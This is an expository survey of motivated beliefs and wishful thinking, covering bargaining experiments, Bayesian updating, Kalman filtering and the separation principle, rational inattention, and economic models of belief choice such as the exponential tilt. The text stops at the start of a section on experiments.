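# Motivated beliefs: how goals can distort what an agent believes

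## How a goal can enter an agent's picture of the world

A motivated belief is one that differs from what an agent's evidence supports because of what the agent wants. The agent can be a person, a firm, an industrial controller, a computer program or anything else that estimates how things stand and acts on the estimate to achieve a goal. The most familiar kind of motivated belief is wishful thinking, or desirability bias, in which someone judges an outcome more probable because they want it. One cause of wishful thinking is motivated reasoning, which means searching for, weighing or interpreting reasons so as to reach a preferred conclusion. But wants also shape thinking in unobjectionable ways. For example, a sailor studies the weather forecast more closely than an office worker does and is better informed as a result. Much of the research on motivated beliefs addresses the difficult problem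 of distinguishing such influences from wishful thinking.

In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 business students bargained in pairs over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. The experimenters assigned the roles of plaintiff and defendant at random and gave both sides the same 27 pages of testimony and background. Before bargaining, each student guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and close guesses earned money or course points. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs that received no further instruction, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants'. The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, and their gap averaged $4,676, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

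### Four places where a goal can act

The students' wish to come out ahead could have acted at four points. It could have changed which information they gathered, if a plaintiff read the helpful testimony closely and skimmed the rest. It could have changed the beliefs they formed, if plaintiffs and defendants gave the same testimony different weight. It could have changed only the beliefs they stated, if a plaintiff gave a high figure as an opening bid. Or it could have changed only their actions, since a plaintiff who can't afford legal fees may settle early while judging the odds exactly as the defendant does.

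The difference between the second and third of these comes up constantly, so it needs its own terms. A held belief is the estimate that an agent represents and acts on, and a stated belief is the one it reports. Here the evidence favours a difference in held beliefs. The experimenters paid for accuracy, so students stood to lose money by misreporting their guesses. The guesses were also related to behaviour. Pairs that settled had differed by $6,562 on average, compared with $41,800 for pairs that failed to settle, and the exercise of listing weaknesses cut the rate of failure from 35% to 4%. The experiment is less decisive about whether a difference in information played a part. Everyone received the same pages but may not have absorbed the same things from them, and Babcock and colleagues think that people neglect or discount the evidence against their own side until something makes them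 look at it.

*Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) starts from Block and Marschak's 1960 observation that ordinary data on choices don't separate what people want from what they perceive. Someone who carries an umbrella on a clear morning may expect rain, or may just hate getting wet.

### Updating without wishes

An agent's world model is the part of the agent, or the information in it, that represents how things are and what will happen. In a person it is a loose collection of expectations, while in a controller it may be a few equations and a list of probabilities. Bayes' rule is the usual standard for how a world model should change given new evidence.

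The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a signal is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, then a signal in favour has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a signal against has a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. With a prior (the probability before the evidence) of 0.5, the odds start at 1 to 1. A signal in favour makes them 4 to 1, which gives a posterior (the probability after the evidence) of 0.8, and a signal against makes them 1 to 4, which gives a posterior of 0.2.

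Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)

In natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and the 80% signal adds or subtracts 1.39. The sum has one term for what the agent already believed and one for the evidence, but none for how much the agent wants the claim to be true.

### The separation principle

One might still suspect that an agent with a lot at stake does better with an estimate that leans towards caution. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, has a precise answer for an important class of problems. A controller has to steer something that it cannot observe directly, such as a ship whose position it knows only through imperfect instruments. The state x moves by a linear rule, and the instruments return a reading z:

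next x = Ax + Bu + w

z = Cx + v

Here u is the controller's action, w is random disturbance and v is instrument error. Both w and v are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve) and independent of everything else. A, B and C are fixed matrices. The loss is quadratic, x′Tx + u′Ru summed over time, where T sets the penalty for being off target and R the penalty for steering. The. task is to choose each u from the readings so far to minimize the expected total loss.

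The best controller for this problem consists of an estimator, which works out the state from the readings, and an actuator, which works out the control from the estimate. According to the separation principle, which Kreidl (2025) sets out in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, an engineer can design the best estimator without knowing the costs or how the actuator will use the estimate.

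The estimator in question is the Kalman filter. At each step it predicts where the state should have moved and then corrects the prediction by a share of the surprise. With a single number to track, and an instrument that reads it directly,

estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), where K = P/(P + V)

P is the variance of the prediction and V is the variance of the instrument's error. Suppose the filter predicts that a ship is 30 metres off course with a variance of 12, and the instrument reads 50 metres with an error variance of 4. K is then 0.75 and the estimate is 45 metres. T and R do not enter this calculation. If the owner makes the penalty for straying from the course ten times as large, the controller steers back harder, but the estimate stays at 45 metres.

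The principle holds more widely than this, at a price. For any controller that collects all its readings in one place and remembers them, as Kreidl explains, the work still splits into estimating and acting, but the estimator may have to pass on the whole probability distribution over states. In the linear case with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs the actuator needs only the mean. (In some other control problems the costs do belong inside the estimate, and a later section takes those up.)

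Kreidl shows where costs enter a decision with the example of a machine that is either working or faulty. In each period the operator can run it, run it with a diagnostic test, or repair it. The ordinary monitor is right 70% of the time. The test raises this to 90% and costs 1, a repair costs 5, and running a faulty machine for a period costs 10. The operator uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the machine is faulty from the failure rate and the accuracy figures, without using any of the costs. The costs determine how high that probability must be before the operator should act. In the last period, the operator should repair the machine if the probability of a fault exceeds 5/10. If running a faulty machine cost 50, the threshold would fall to 5/50, and a one-in-eight probability of a fault would be enough to justify a repair.

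Costs also determine what the operator measures. With six periods to plan for, the test is worth buying only if it costs less than about 1.2, and never in the last period, when no later decision could use the result. An operator who dreads breakdowns will therefore test more and make repairs on slight suspicion. This may seem pessimistic to a colleague, even if the operator's estimate of the probability of a fault is ordinary.

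### Rational inattention

Economists have a general theory of choosing what to measure, called rational inattention. In this theory, attention is scarce, so an agent chooses what to observe based on its value for decisions, then updates correctly on what it observes. Christopher Sims founded the approach in 2003. In 2015, Matějka and McKay, and separately Caplin and Dean, worked out the version for single decisions. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the research that followed.

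The agent starts with a prior over the states of the world x. It picks a signal of any form it likes, pays for it, updates by Bayes' rule and takes an action y. Its problem is to maximise

E[U(y, x)] − λ I(y; x)

U(y, x) is the payoff from action y in state x. I(y; x) is the mutual information, the amount by which the signal is expected to reduce uncertainty about x, and λ is the penalty per unit of information. The formula can use the action in place of the signal because an optimising agent never distinguishes between two signals that would lead it to the same action. In the solution, the probability of taking action y in state x is proportional to p(y) × exp(U(y, x)/λ), where p(y) is how often the agent takes that action overall.

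An agent acquires better information when the stakes are higher. Suppose there are two equally likely states and two actions, with a payoff of 1 for the action that fits the state and 0 for the other. With λ = 0.72, the formula has the agent choosing correctly 80% of the time, so in effect it has acquired the 80% signal from the earlier example. If the payoff doubles, the agent acquires a better signal and chooses correctly 94% of the time. Payoffs can also make an agent more attentive in some states than in others. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a manager who attends more closely when demand is weak, and so sets prices precisely in slumps and loosely in booms.

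This agent's goals determine how much it knows and about what, but they don't make its beliefs more optimistic. If we add a prize that the agent receives in one of the two states whatever it does, it will want that state to be the true one. But the prize's expected value depends only on the prior, which no choice of signal can change, so the agent's attention, posteriors and actions all stay the same.

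### Why honest posteriors average to the prior

Behind this lies a property of all correct updating, which Maćkowiak and colleagues write into the problem as a constraint under the name of Bayesian rationality. Take the posterior probability of state x after each possible signal s, weight it by the probability of getting that signal, and add up:

Σ P(s) × P(x | s) = Σ P(x, s) = P(x)

Before it sees the evidence, an honest agent must expect its later belief to equal its prior, on average. If it could foresee becoming more confident, it would already have grounds for more confidence. With a prior of 0.5, the 80% signal moves an honest agent to 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half, which averages 0.5. The 94% signal moves it to 0.94 or 0.06, which also averages 0.5. A less attentive agent's posteriors stay closer to the prior, so inattention leaves gaps in its knowledge but doesn't bias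 its beliefs towards good news on average. The expected belief is calculated with the agent's own probabilities, so a bad prior can still mislead it, and an honest agent can be wrong in any given case.

Selective search need not distort an agent's beliefs, as long as the agent accounts for how it selected the evidence. Suppose investors receive one report on each of many companies, half of which are sound. The reports are 80% accurate, and the headline shows whether a report is favourable. The investors read every favourable report and throw away half of the unfavourable ones unread. Investors who remember why they threw a report away know that it was unfavourable, so they put the probability that the company is sound at 0.2. Investors who treat an unread report as no evidence leave the probability at 0.5. This second group ends up with a probability of 0.8 for half the companies, 0.2 for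 a quarter and 0.5 for a quarter, which averages 0.575 when it should average 0.5. They gave every report they read its proper weight, so the error comes entirely from ignoring their own selection.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, acknowledge that selective attention and memory need not bias someone who understands the selection and corrects for it. But they think people are unlikely to do this, and cite experiments by Enke and others. If they are right, a goal that only steers a person's search will often distort the person's beliefs as well.

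A wish can also change a belief directly. Suppose an agent has the same prior of 0.5 and sees the same 80% signal, but adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever state it wants. After a favourable signal its log-odds are 1.39 + 1 = 2.39, a probability of about 0.92. After an unfavourable one they are −1.39 + 1 = −0.39, or about 0.40. The average is 0.66, and no honest treatment of any signal, however selective, could raise it that far from a prior of 0.5. Yet the agent still becomes more confident after good news and less confident after bad, so someone who saw only one of its updates might not notice anything odd.

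In the standard economic model, an agent has no reason to distort its beliefs. Caplin and Leahy (2019) point out in *Wishful Thinking* that probabilities in that model only weight outcomes, so getting them wrong only leads to mistakes. Belief utility, the satisfaction or distress that comes from holding a belief, apart from the actions it leads to, can give an agent a reason. An agent that enjoys looking forward to good outcomes gains something by overestimating their probability. The added 1 is a two-state instance of the exponential tilt, which multiplies each outcome's probability by the exponential of its scaled payoff and then renormalises. The next section derives the tilt.

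### The fixed-evidence test

Checking whether posteriors average to the prior requires knowing the prior and the accuracy of the signal, and we seldom know either outside a laboratory. The log-odds sum has no term for what the agent wants, so a more practical test is to hold the evidence fixed, vary only what the agent wants, and see whether the belief changes. In an undistorted world model the belief would stay the same, but the business students' guesses shifted by more than $20,000.

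Varying only what an agent wants is hard. In 2013 Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey reported that people at risk of Huntington disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder, seldom take the genetic test for it and are far too optimistic about their health. They attributed this to the comfort of believing oneself healthy. Klinowski and Paulsen replied in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* (2013) that the disease disrupts brain circuits needed for awareness of one's own deficits. Patients underrate their own impairments while rating other people's accurately. In the data of Oster and colleagues, some participants put their risk at zero when their visible symptoms implied 99% or more, and this was most common among those with the plainest symptoms. Motivated belief may well account for the optimism of participants without the gene. But among those who carry it, the people with the most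 to dread also have an illness that can impair their awareness of its symptoms, so comparing them with healthier people varies both motive and awareness.

Politics poses a different problem because people rarely start with the same beliefs. Little and Nunnari explain that a voter who sincerely trusts a party's judgement will rationally find arguments for its policies more persuasive, but a voter who merely wants the party to be right will look much the same. To tell the two apart, they give everyone the same information and vary when people acquire the motive. Correct updating adds up what a person learns, and the order doesn't change the total, so it should not matter whether people learn which side they are on before or after seeing the evidence.

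*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier version of the lawsuit experiment, from 1995, in which some participants learned their role before they read the case and others only after they had read it and guessed the award. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants again settled less often when they knew their role first, though the effect was substantially smaller than in the original.

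Little and Nunnari applied the method to American ballot propositions. Learning a party's endorsement before the arguments rather than after made no detectable difference to people's views, but order did matter when participants had to argue a side. When they found out their side only after reading the information, those who argued for a proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Since everyone had read the same material by the end, the increase points to motivated handling of the evidence. Further analyses, which Little and Nunnari ran after seeing the data, suggest that selective attention produced some of it. With people, an experimenter can control what evidence is supplied but not what is taken in. So when people fail the test, it shows that a goal distorted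 their conclusions, but not whether it affected their attention or how they weighed the evidence.

Failing the test is a more serious fault than leaving things unobserved, and the difference is clearest when more evidence comes in. An agent that has not looked stays near its prior, and a probability near 0.5 gives it a reason to look. The agent at 0.92 sees less left to learn. If it adds 1 to its log-odds only once, a long run of signals will eventually outweigh the addition. If it adds 1 at every signal, more evidence makes its error worse. When the wanted state is false, each 80% signal lowers an honest observer's log-odds by 0.83 on average. The wishful agent adds 1 each time, so its log-odds rise by about 0.17 per signal, and given enough evidence it becomes certain of something false.

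The distortion also outlasts the goal that caused it. Under the separation principle, an engineer can give a controller a new purpose by changing the cost function and keeping the estimator. A world model that is incomplete but undistorted can be reused in the same way, at worst with some further measurements. In a distorted model, the old goal still affects the probabilities, and nobody can remove its effect without knowing the size and direction of the distortion.

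## Economic models in which people choose what to believe

In the standard economic model, a false belief can lead to mistakes but can't make anyone better off, because no action does better on average than the one that is best under the true probabilities. For example, say a worker in a chemical plant has a 5% chance of an accident that would cost 50, and protective gear costs 1 and removes the risk. Going without the gear means an expected loss of 2.5, so it is worth buying. A worker who believes the risk is 1% expects to lose only 0.5, goes without, and ends up 1.5 worse off on average. If there is no gear to buy, the false belief neither harms nor helps the worker.

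But workers also feel fear, and their fear depends on how large they believe the risk is. Caplin and Leahy trace this idea to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that people care about the future only because their beliefs about it affect how they feel now. Economists call such feelings, including dread, hope and suspense, anticipatory utility. Most models of belief choice rely on this kind of belief utility. When a model includes it, a worker who underestimates the risk gets some relief to weigh against the loss of 1.5.

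An economic model in which people choose their beliefs must include something that stops them from believing whatever they like. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* gives an example with no such limit. An agent has to reach a target partly by effort and partly by luck. Luck contributes nothing on average and the agent dislikes effort, so its best plan is to cover half the distance by effort. But if it can believe anything, it chooses to believe that luck is certain to cover the whole distance. It then makes no effort, looks forward to a perfect result, and on average gets much less than it expected.

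### Deriving the exponential tilt

Caplin and Leahy prevent this by making beliefs more costly the further they stray from the evidence. Let s now stand for a state of the world. An impartial observer gives it probability μ(s), the agent comes to believe p(s), and u(s) is the payoff the agent looks forward to in that state. The agent picks p to maximise

Σ p(s) u(s) − (1/θ) Σ p(s) log[p(s)/μ(s)]

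The first sum is the payoff the agent anticipates under its chosen belief. The second is the relative entropy of p from μ, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. The parameter θ measures how easily the agent can distort its beliefs. Caplin and Leahy chose relative entropy because it reflects how hard it would be to tell p from μ using data, so the penalty is largest for beliefs that experience plainly contradicts. They think of μ as the opinion of an unbiased expert, whom the agent understands but knows to be fallible.

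At the best belief, the agent can't gain by moving a sliver of probability from one state to another. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same in every state:

u(s) − (1/θ)(log[p(s)/μ(s)] + 1) = constant

Solving for p(s), and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

p(s) = μ(s) exp(θu(s)) / Σ μ(s′) exp(θu(s′))

This is the exponential tilt. The denominator is the same for every state, so it cancels when we compare any two states A and B:

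log[p(A)/p(B)] = log[μ(A)/μ(B)] + θ[u(A) − u(B)]

The wish adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the evidence. If θ is 1 and the payoffs differ by 1, that amount is 1, the same as for the wishful agent in the previous section.

A fixed shift in log-odds changes probabilities near the middle of the range most. Adding 1 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but raises 0.01 only to 0.027 and 0.99 only to 0.996, and leaves zero unchanged. The effect is largest when the good state is somewhat less likely than not. For example, an agent that should put its chances at 0.4 puts them at 0.64. Caplin and Leahy suggest that this may help explain why people accept bets that favour the house.

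The tilt also affects what people do. In one of Caplin and Leahy's examples, a task costs 1 if the agent does it now. Later, the task will cost 0.5 if the agent is free and 2 if it is busy, with equal odds. Waiting has an expected cost of 1.25, so an honest agent does the task now. With θ = 1, a wishful agent that considers waiting puts the chance of being free at 82%, expects a cost of 0.77, and procrastinates. It only narrowly prefers waiting, though, because distorting its belief also has a cost. With that cost included, waiting comes to 0.99 against 1 for acting now, and an agent with θ = 0.95 would do the task at once.

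### Payoffs as if they were evidence

Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, derives the same formula without assuming that people get utility from their beliefs or choose them. Mayraz sets conditions on how beliefs may vary with a person's interests, then proves that only the exponential tilt satisfies them. The two most important conditions are that the relative probability of two states may depend only on the payoffs in those states, and that adding the same amount to every payoff must leave beliefs unchanged. Together they imply that adding to a payoff multiplies the weight on its state by a factor that depends only on the amount added, and the only continuous functions with this property are exponentials. Mayraz calls the equivalent of θ the coefficient of relative optimism, which is negative for a pessimist.

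The scaled payoff difference plays the same role in the tilt as the log likelihood ratio does in Bayes' rule. Mayraz says that optimists treat the payoff in a state as if it were evidence for that state, and so behave like Bayesians who think that nature is on their side. A tilt of 1 shifts their beliefs as much as a favourable signal that is right 73% of the time.

A less obvious consequence of this analogy is that irrelevant news can change a person's beliefs. Mayraz describes a manager who is working on a merger and hopes for promotion. The merger may succeed or fail, and it may or may not matter for the promotion, with all four combinations equally likely. The manager's payoff is 1 if the merger matters and succeeds, −1 if it matters and fails, and 0 otherwise. With a coefficient of log 2, the manager puts the chance of success at 2/3, but raises it to 4/5 on learning that the merger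 matters for promotion. The manager applies Bayes' rule correctly, but starts from distorted beliefs in which the two unrelated facts are correlated.

### Tilting once and tilting at every update

Caplin and Leahy model two ways an agent could apply the tilt. In their cumulative model, the agent applies it once, to the conclusion that all of its evidence supports. In their flow model, the agent applies it to its reading of each new signal and uses the result as its prior for the next.

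Over time these habits lead to very different beliefs. Take again the 80% signals and the false preferred state from the previous section, where each signal lowers the log-odds by 0.83 on average. If an agent starts from even odds and adds 1 only once, its log-odds after n signals average 1 − 0.83n. At that average, it leans towards the truth by the second signal, and after ten signals it gives the false state a probability below 0.1%. If the agent instead adds 1 at every signal, its log-odds average 0.17n. At that average, it gives the false state a probability of 84% after ten signals and more than 99.9% after fifty.

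That result depends on the quality of the evidence. Signals that are right 85% of the time lower the log-odds by 1.21 on average, which is more than the agent adds, so it eventually reaches the truth. The break-even accuracy is about 82%. An agent with this habit could therefore be reliable where evidence is clear but become confidently wrong where it is unclear, even if there is a lot of it. The size of the distortion also depends on how the evidence is grouped. The agent adds 1 if it reads ten reports at one sitting and treats them as a single piece of news, but 10 if it reads them on ten different days.

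Adding a constant simplifies the flow model. In a 2016 draft, Caplin and Leahy show that the agent multiplies its reading of a signal by exp(θu) when its prior is uniform, but that otherwise the distortion depends on the prior. They conclude only that beliefs may move further and further from reality if the payoffs stay the same.

The flow model can explain polarisation, in which people with opposed views see the same evidence and each grow more confident. Suppose two people want opposite things and read a report that favours neither side. An honest reader would add nothing to the log-odds, but one of these two adds 1 and the other subtracts 1. The cumulative model can't produce this, because any news that makes an honest reader think a state more likely makes everyone think it more likely.

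The models also differ in what happens when the wish disappears. In the cumulative model, the belief immediately returns to what the evidence supports, even if the agent has learned nothing new. In the flow model, the distorted readings are already part of the agent's prior, so the error remains. Caplin and Leahy suggest that people may do some of both, distorting the news from day to day and occasionally reassessing everything they know. If so, the damage from repeated distortion would depend on how often people reassess.

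### Weighing comfort against mistakes

In other economists' models, the consequences of a false belief limit how far people distort it. The best-known early example is a 1982 model by George Akerlof and William Dickens, in which someone takes a job in a hazardous industry. As Caplin and Leahy describe it, the worker may understate the risk to reduce fear, and may then go without safety equipment. The worker uses the true probabilities to weigh the relief from fear against the harm from that mistake, and the solutions tend to be all or nothing.

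In the chemical worker's case, the gear looks worth its price as long as the worker believes the risk is at least 2%, so lowering the belief from 5% to 2% reduces dread without changing the decision to buy the gear. Below 2%, the worker forgoes the gear and takes an expected loss of 1.5. Suppose that, until the gear becomes available, each percentage point of believed risk causes dread equivalent to a loss of 0.5. Removing the last two points would then save only 1, which is less than 1.5, so the worker stops at 2%. If each point causes dread equivalent to a loss of 1, removing them saves 2, and the worker lowers the belief to zero.

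In Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, the agent chooses its prior once, at the beginning of life. From then on it updates by Bayes' rule and does whatever seems best. In Brunnermeier and Parker's two-period example, leaving out discounting, the prior maximises

W = ½ × (expected utility under the chosen belief) + ½ × (expected utility under the true probabilities)

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, beliefs affect both the pleasure of looking forward and what happens on average. Their central point is that a small optimistic bias typically brings a first-order gain in anticipation but only a second-order loss in outcomes.

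Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility can bet part of their wealth at even money, and the true probability of winning is 0.6. Someone who believes the probability is q will bet a share 2q − 1, so an investor with the correct belief bets 20%. Raising q to 0.65 raises the bet to 30%. This adds 0.026 to anticipated utility and lowers true expected utility by only 0.005, because small changes in the stake make little difference near the best bet. Larger errors lower it disproportionately more. W reaches its maximum at a belief of about 0.82, where the investor bets about 65% of their wealth. This investor has lower true expected utility than one who never bets, but the gain in anticipated utility outweighs the loss.

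In a 2002 paper on self-confidence, Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole studied beliefs that are useful as well as comforting. A person with weak willpower may finish a difficult project only if they overrate their ability, so they have a reason to forget discouraging news. Whether this makes people too optimistic overall depends on whether they allow for their own forgetting. Suppose half of all people receive bad news about their ability, and half of those forget it. Someone who remembers no bad news should conclude that the chance of never having received any is 2/3. If everyone reasons like this, people who forgot bad news are too hopeful, people who never received any aren't hopeful enough, and the average belief is correct. Selective memory makes people too optimistic on average only when those who remember no bad news assume they never received any, like the investors in the previous section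 who ignored the reports they had thrown away.

### Beliefs that follow what a person already has

In *Twisting the truth* (Kovach, 2020), people give extra weight to the states in which their current holdings do well. The model has neither a choice of beliefs nor a cost. For example, a driver who would prefer an electric car inherits shares in an oil company, comes to think strict environmental rules are less likely, and now prefers a petrol car. Protecting against risk would have given the driver a mild reason to prefer the electric car.

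The exponential tilt is one special case of this model. In another, people leave their beliefs alone when payoffs are moderate and distort them only when something especially good or bad is possible. In a third, a person's belief is a mixture of the honest belief and certainty of getting the best outcome. With a 20% weight on that certainty, a person who would honestly estimate the chance of the best outcome at 0.25 believes it is 0.4.

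Kovach also shows that wishful thinking can stop people from sharing risks. In a market with two equally likely states, one trader might own 80% of the wealth in the first state and 20% in the second, while another trader owns the rest. Traders with accurate beliefs would swap until each had half of the wealth in both states. At a certain strength of wishful thinking, each trader believes that their own good state is 80% likely, and they don't trade. If they are even more wishful, they trade in the wrong direction and take on more risk. Prices remain correct in all these cases, so an observer couldn't detect the problem from prices alone.

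### Other ways of measuring the distortion

The exponential form depends on measuring distortion by relative entropy. Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, keep Caplin and Leahy's set-up but allow a whole family of distance measures. Their example has a good state that pays 4 and a bad state that pays 0. With the weight on the cost set at 1, their formulas give these beliefs about the good state:

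| Honest probability | Relative entropy | Modified chi-squared | Burg entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.89 |

Under the modified chi-squared distance, an agent facing even odds of a good and a bad state becomes certain of the good one. This never happens under relative entropy, because the marginal penalty for lowering a probability rises without limit as the probability approaches zero. Under Burg entropy, the agent gives a 75% chance to something that the evidence rules out. This agent chooses an asset that pays 4 only in an impossible state over a sure 1. Burgh and Melo suggest that such beliefs could help explain why people fall for digital-asset scams.

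Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, study an agent that can distort its beliefs freely up to a limit but no further. For example, if there are ten equally likely outcomes and the agent can multiply any probability by at most five, it gives the best two a probability of 0.5 each and the other eight a probability of zero.

Burgh and Melo prove that the agent shifts probability towards states with higher payoffs for every smooth, strictly convex distance they consider, so the direction of the bias doesn't depend on these choices. But they do affect whether evidence can correct the bias. Someone who updates from a probability of zero by Bayes' rule will stay at zero, whereas enough evidence can still overcome a single exponential tilt. Yet economists have little basis for choosing the cost function. Caplin and Leahy give a reason for using relative entropy, but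 they leave open how people actually distort their beliefs. Mayraz derives the exponential from conditions that are meant as simplifications, and Kovach obtains wishful thinking without the condition about adding a constant to every payoff. The exponential tilt is best treated as a simple benchmark whose exact shape needs testing.

### Stakes, ambiguity and the price of error

The models differ most sharply on whether people think more clearly when the stakes are high. High stakes can mean that someone badly wants an outcome or that mistakes about it do a lot of harm, and the models treat these differently. Suppose that overestimating the probability of a good outcome by b gives a person vb of pleasure, where v is the strength of the wish, and leads to mistakes that reduce their welfare by Cb². In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the person weighs the pleasure against the harm and chooses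 b = v/(2C). In Mayraz's model, the person adds to their log-odds an amount that is proportional to v and doesn't depend on C.

Suppose one person weighs the comfort of a belief against the harm from mistakes, while another person's bias depends only on how strongly they wish the belief were true. If mistakes become twice as harmful, the first person's bias halves and the second's doesn't change. If the wish and the harm both double, the first person's bias stays the same and the second's grows. Mayraz points out that in models of the first kind, bias becomes extreme as the decisions involved become trivial and vanishes as they become very important. Those models also can't describe a bias that makes people worse off overall, since people adopt only the distortions that benefit them on balance.

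In Mayraz's model, bias grows with uncertainty, so high stakes reduce it only if they lead people to gather better information. If the payoff rises steadily with some normally distributed quantity, the tilt shifts the mean in proportion to the variance and leaves the variance unchanged. In the previous section's ship example, the instrument reading cut the variance of the ship's position from 12 to 3, so a tilt that would have moved the estimate by 12 metres before the reading would move it by only 3 metres afterwards. Where no good information is available, Mayraz expects substantial bias even in decisions where it does great harm. Mayraz cites two studies in support, one of price forecasts and one of truck drivers. The next section covers such tests.

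Mayraz uses the model to explain why longer sentences seem to deter crime less than better policing does. A longer sentence makes an active criminal wish more strongly not to be caught, which lowers their estimate of the chance of capture. If b is what the criminal would lose by taking an ordinary job and ψ is the coefficient of optimism, increasing the severity of punishment beyond b + 1/ψ makes crime more attractive. Better policing doesn't have this effect. This explanation assumes that criminals distort their estimate of the chance of capture but take the severity of punishment as given. Mayraz acknowledges that under the opposite assumption, making punishment more likely would increase the bias instead. The model doesn't specify which uncertainties a wish can affect.

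Caplin and Leahy's agent also ignores the harm from errors, except where it shows up in the payoffs the agent looks forward to. The agent never uses the honest probabilities to judge an action. Caplin and Leahy accept that distorted beliefs do important harm by leading to bad decisions, but they leave modeling that harm to future work.

| Model | What the agent chooses | When | What limits the bias | Do costly mistakes restrain it? |
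|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akerlof and Dickens | Its belief about a risk | On taking the job | Later mistakes | Yes |
| Bénabou and Tirole | What to remember | After receiving news | The risks of overconfidence | Yes |
| Brunnermeier and Parker | Its prior | Once, before any decision | Later mistakes | Yes |
| Caplin and Leahy, cumulative | Its whole belief | Together with an action | Relative entropy | Not directly |
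| Caplin and Leahy, flow | Its reading of a signal | At every signal | Relative entropy | Not directly |
| Burgh and Melo | Its whole belief | Together with an action | Any of a family of distances | Not directly |
| Mayraz | No belief | Beliefs change with its interests | A fixed degree of optimism | No |
| Kovach | No belief | Beliefs change with its holdings | A fixed weighting rule | No |

People should also be more biased under ambiguity, when they don't know the odds. Caplin and Leahy observe that someone who knows a coin is fair has little room to be hopeful about the next toss, but someone who doesn't know whether it is fair has much more. Their agent therefore likes uncertain options and likes to learn the outcome late, because certainty leaves nothing to be hopeful about. Mayraz predicts no general taste for risk or ambiguity, because people in that model are biased only about events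 in which they already have a stake. An investor with no shares judges the market without bias and becomes optimistic after buying.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, adding an option that people don't take can change which of the other options they prefer, according to a result by Ran Spiegler that Kovach cites. This can happen because people in that model choose their beliefs based partly on the actions available to them. In Kovach's model, beliefs depend only on what a person already has, so adding such an option makes no difference.

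### Who chooses the belief, and could they know?

Caplin and Leahy raise a difficulty with both Akerlof and Dickens's model and Brunnermeier and Parker's. In each, the agent uses the true probabilities to choose a belief and then acts on that belief, as if it had two selves. For example, a worker who weighs the true risk of an accident against the comfort of denying it must already know the true risk. Brunnermeier and Parker separate the two selves by having the agent choose its beliefs before anything else happens, which Caplin and Leahy note could be thought of as parents choosing beliefs for their children. But because beliefs are chosen only at the start, nobody in the model can adopt a new wishful belief later in life.

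Caplin and Leahy's model only partly avoids the difficulty. Their agent doesn't use the honest probabilities to evaluate actions, but it needs them to calculate the penalty for a distortion. The agent acts on the tilted probabilities, so those are its held belief, but some part of it must also keep track of the honest ones. Burgh and Melo, following Anat Bracha and Donald Brown, describe the agent as a rational process that chooses the action and an emotional process that chooses the belief. This makes the division explicit, but the mathematics would be the same if no such processes existed. Mayraz's and Kovach's models don't need any part of the agent to choose its beliefs, but they don't explain why beliefs follow interests.

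It is also unclear how much people could know about their own bias. Caplin and Leahy's agent is sophisticated, meaning that it foresees how each action would change its beliefs. It can even know exactly what an impartial trader believes and still disagree. This is hard to accept, because an agent that knew how much its wish had added to the log-odds could subtract that amount. The model makes more sense if the agent treats the impartial view as just one expert's opinion.

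Mayraz gives a more plausible account of why people might not notice their own bias. When uncertainty is high, a wide range of views is reasonable, and a biased view will usually fall within it. People also have no record that separates the influence of the evidence from that of their wishes.

Even so, people may be able to recognise the situations in which they are likely to go wrong. The investor with a winning probability of 0.6 is again an example, this time under Mayraz's model with a coefficient of 1. Before betting, the investor has no stake and judges the odds correctly, so they bet 20% of their wealth. The bet makes them want to win, and their belief rises to 0.69. If they can then revise the bet, they raise it to 38%. Mayraz shows that a sufficiently optimistic investor would be better off without access to the bet. Investors who know this about themselves can commit to a portfolio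 in advance, but then they can't respond to real news.

An outside observer has a problem too. In Caplin and Leahy's cumulative model, once the agent has chosen the best belief for each action, it ranks actions by

(1/θ) log Σ μ(s) exp(θu(s))

An agent with undistorted beliefs and a taste for risk, whose utility is exp(θu) instead of u, would rank the options in the same order. Burgh and Melo extend this equivalence to their whole family of distance measures. The procrastinator might be overestimating the chance of being free, or might know the odds and enjoy the gamble. To tell which, an observer needs to measure people's beliefs as well as their choices.

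## Experiments on whether people believe what they want

In 1990 the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the evidence on motivated reasoning and argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can build a reasonable case for them. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain that people try to keep up an illusion of objectivity by looking for justifications that seem logical and rest on some evidence. Wishes therefore influence beliefs most when the evidence is ambiguous. Some research suggests that people give up a view they like once the evidence against it becomes overwhelming.

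On this account, people want both to reach a particular conclusion and to be right. An experimenter can vary the first motive by giving people a stake in the answer, and the second by paying them for accuracy. It helps to ask about something people have no prior opinion about, such as the tilt of a striped patch on a screen.

### Judging patterns under threat

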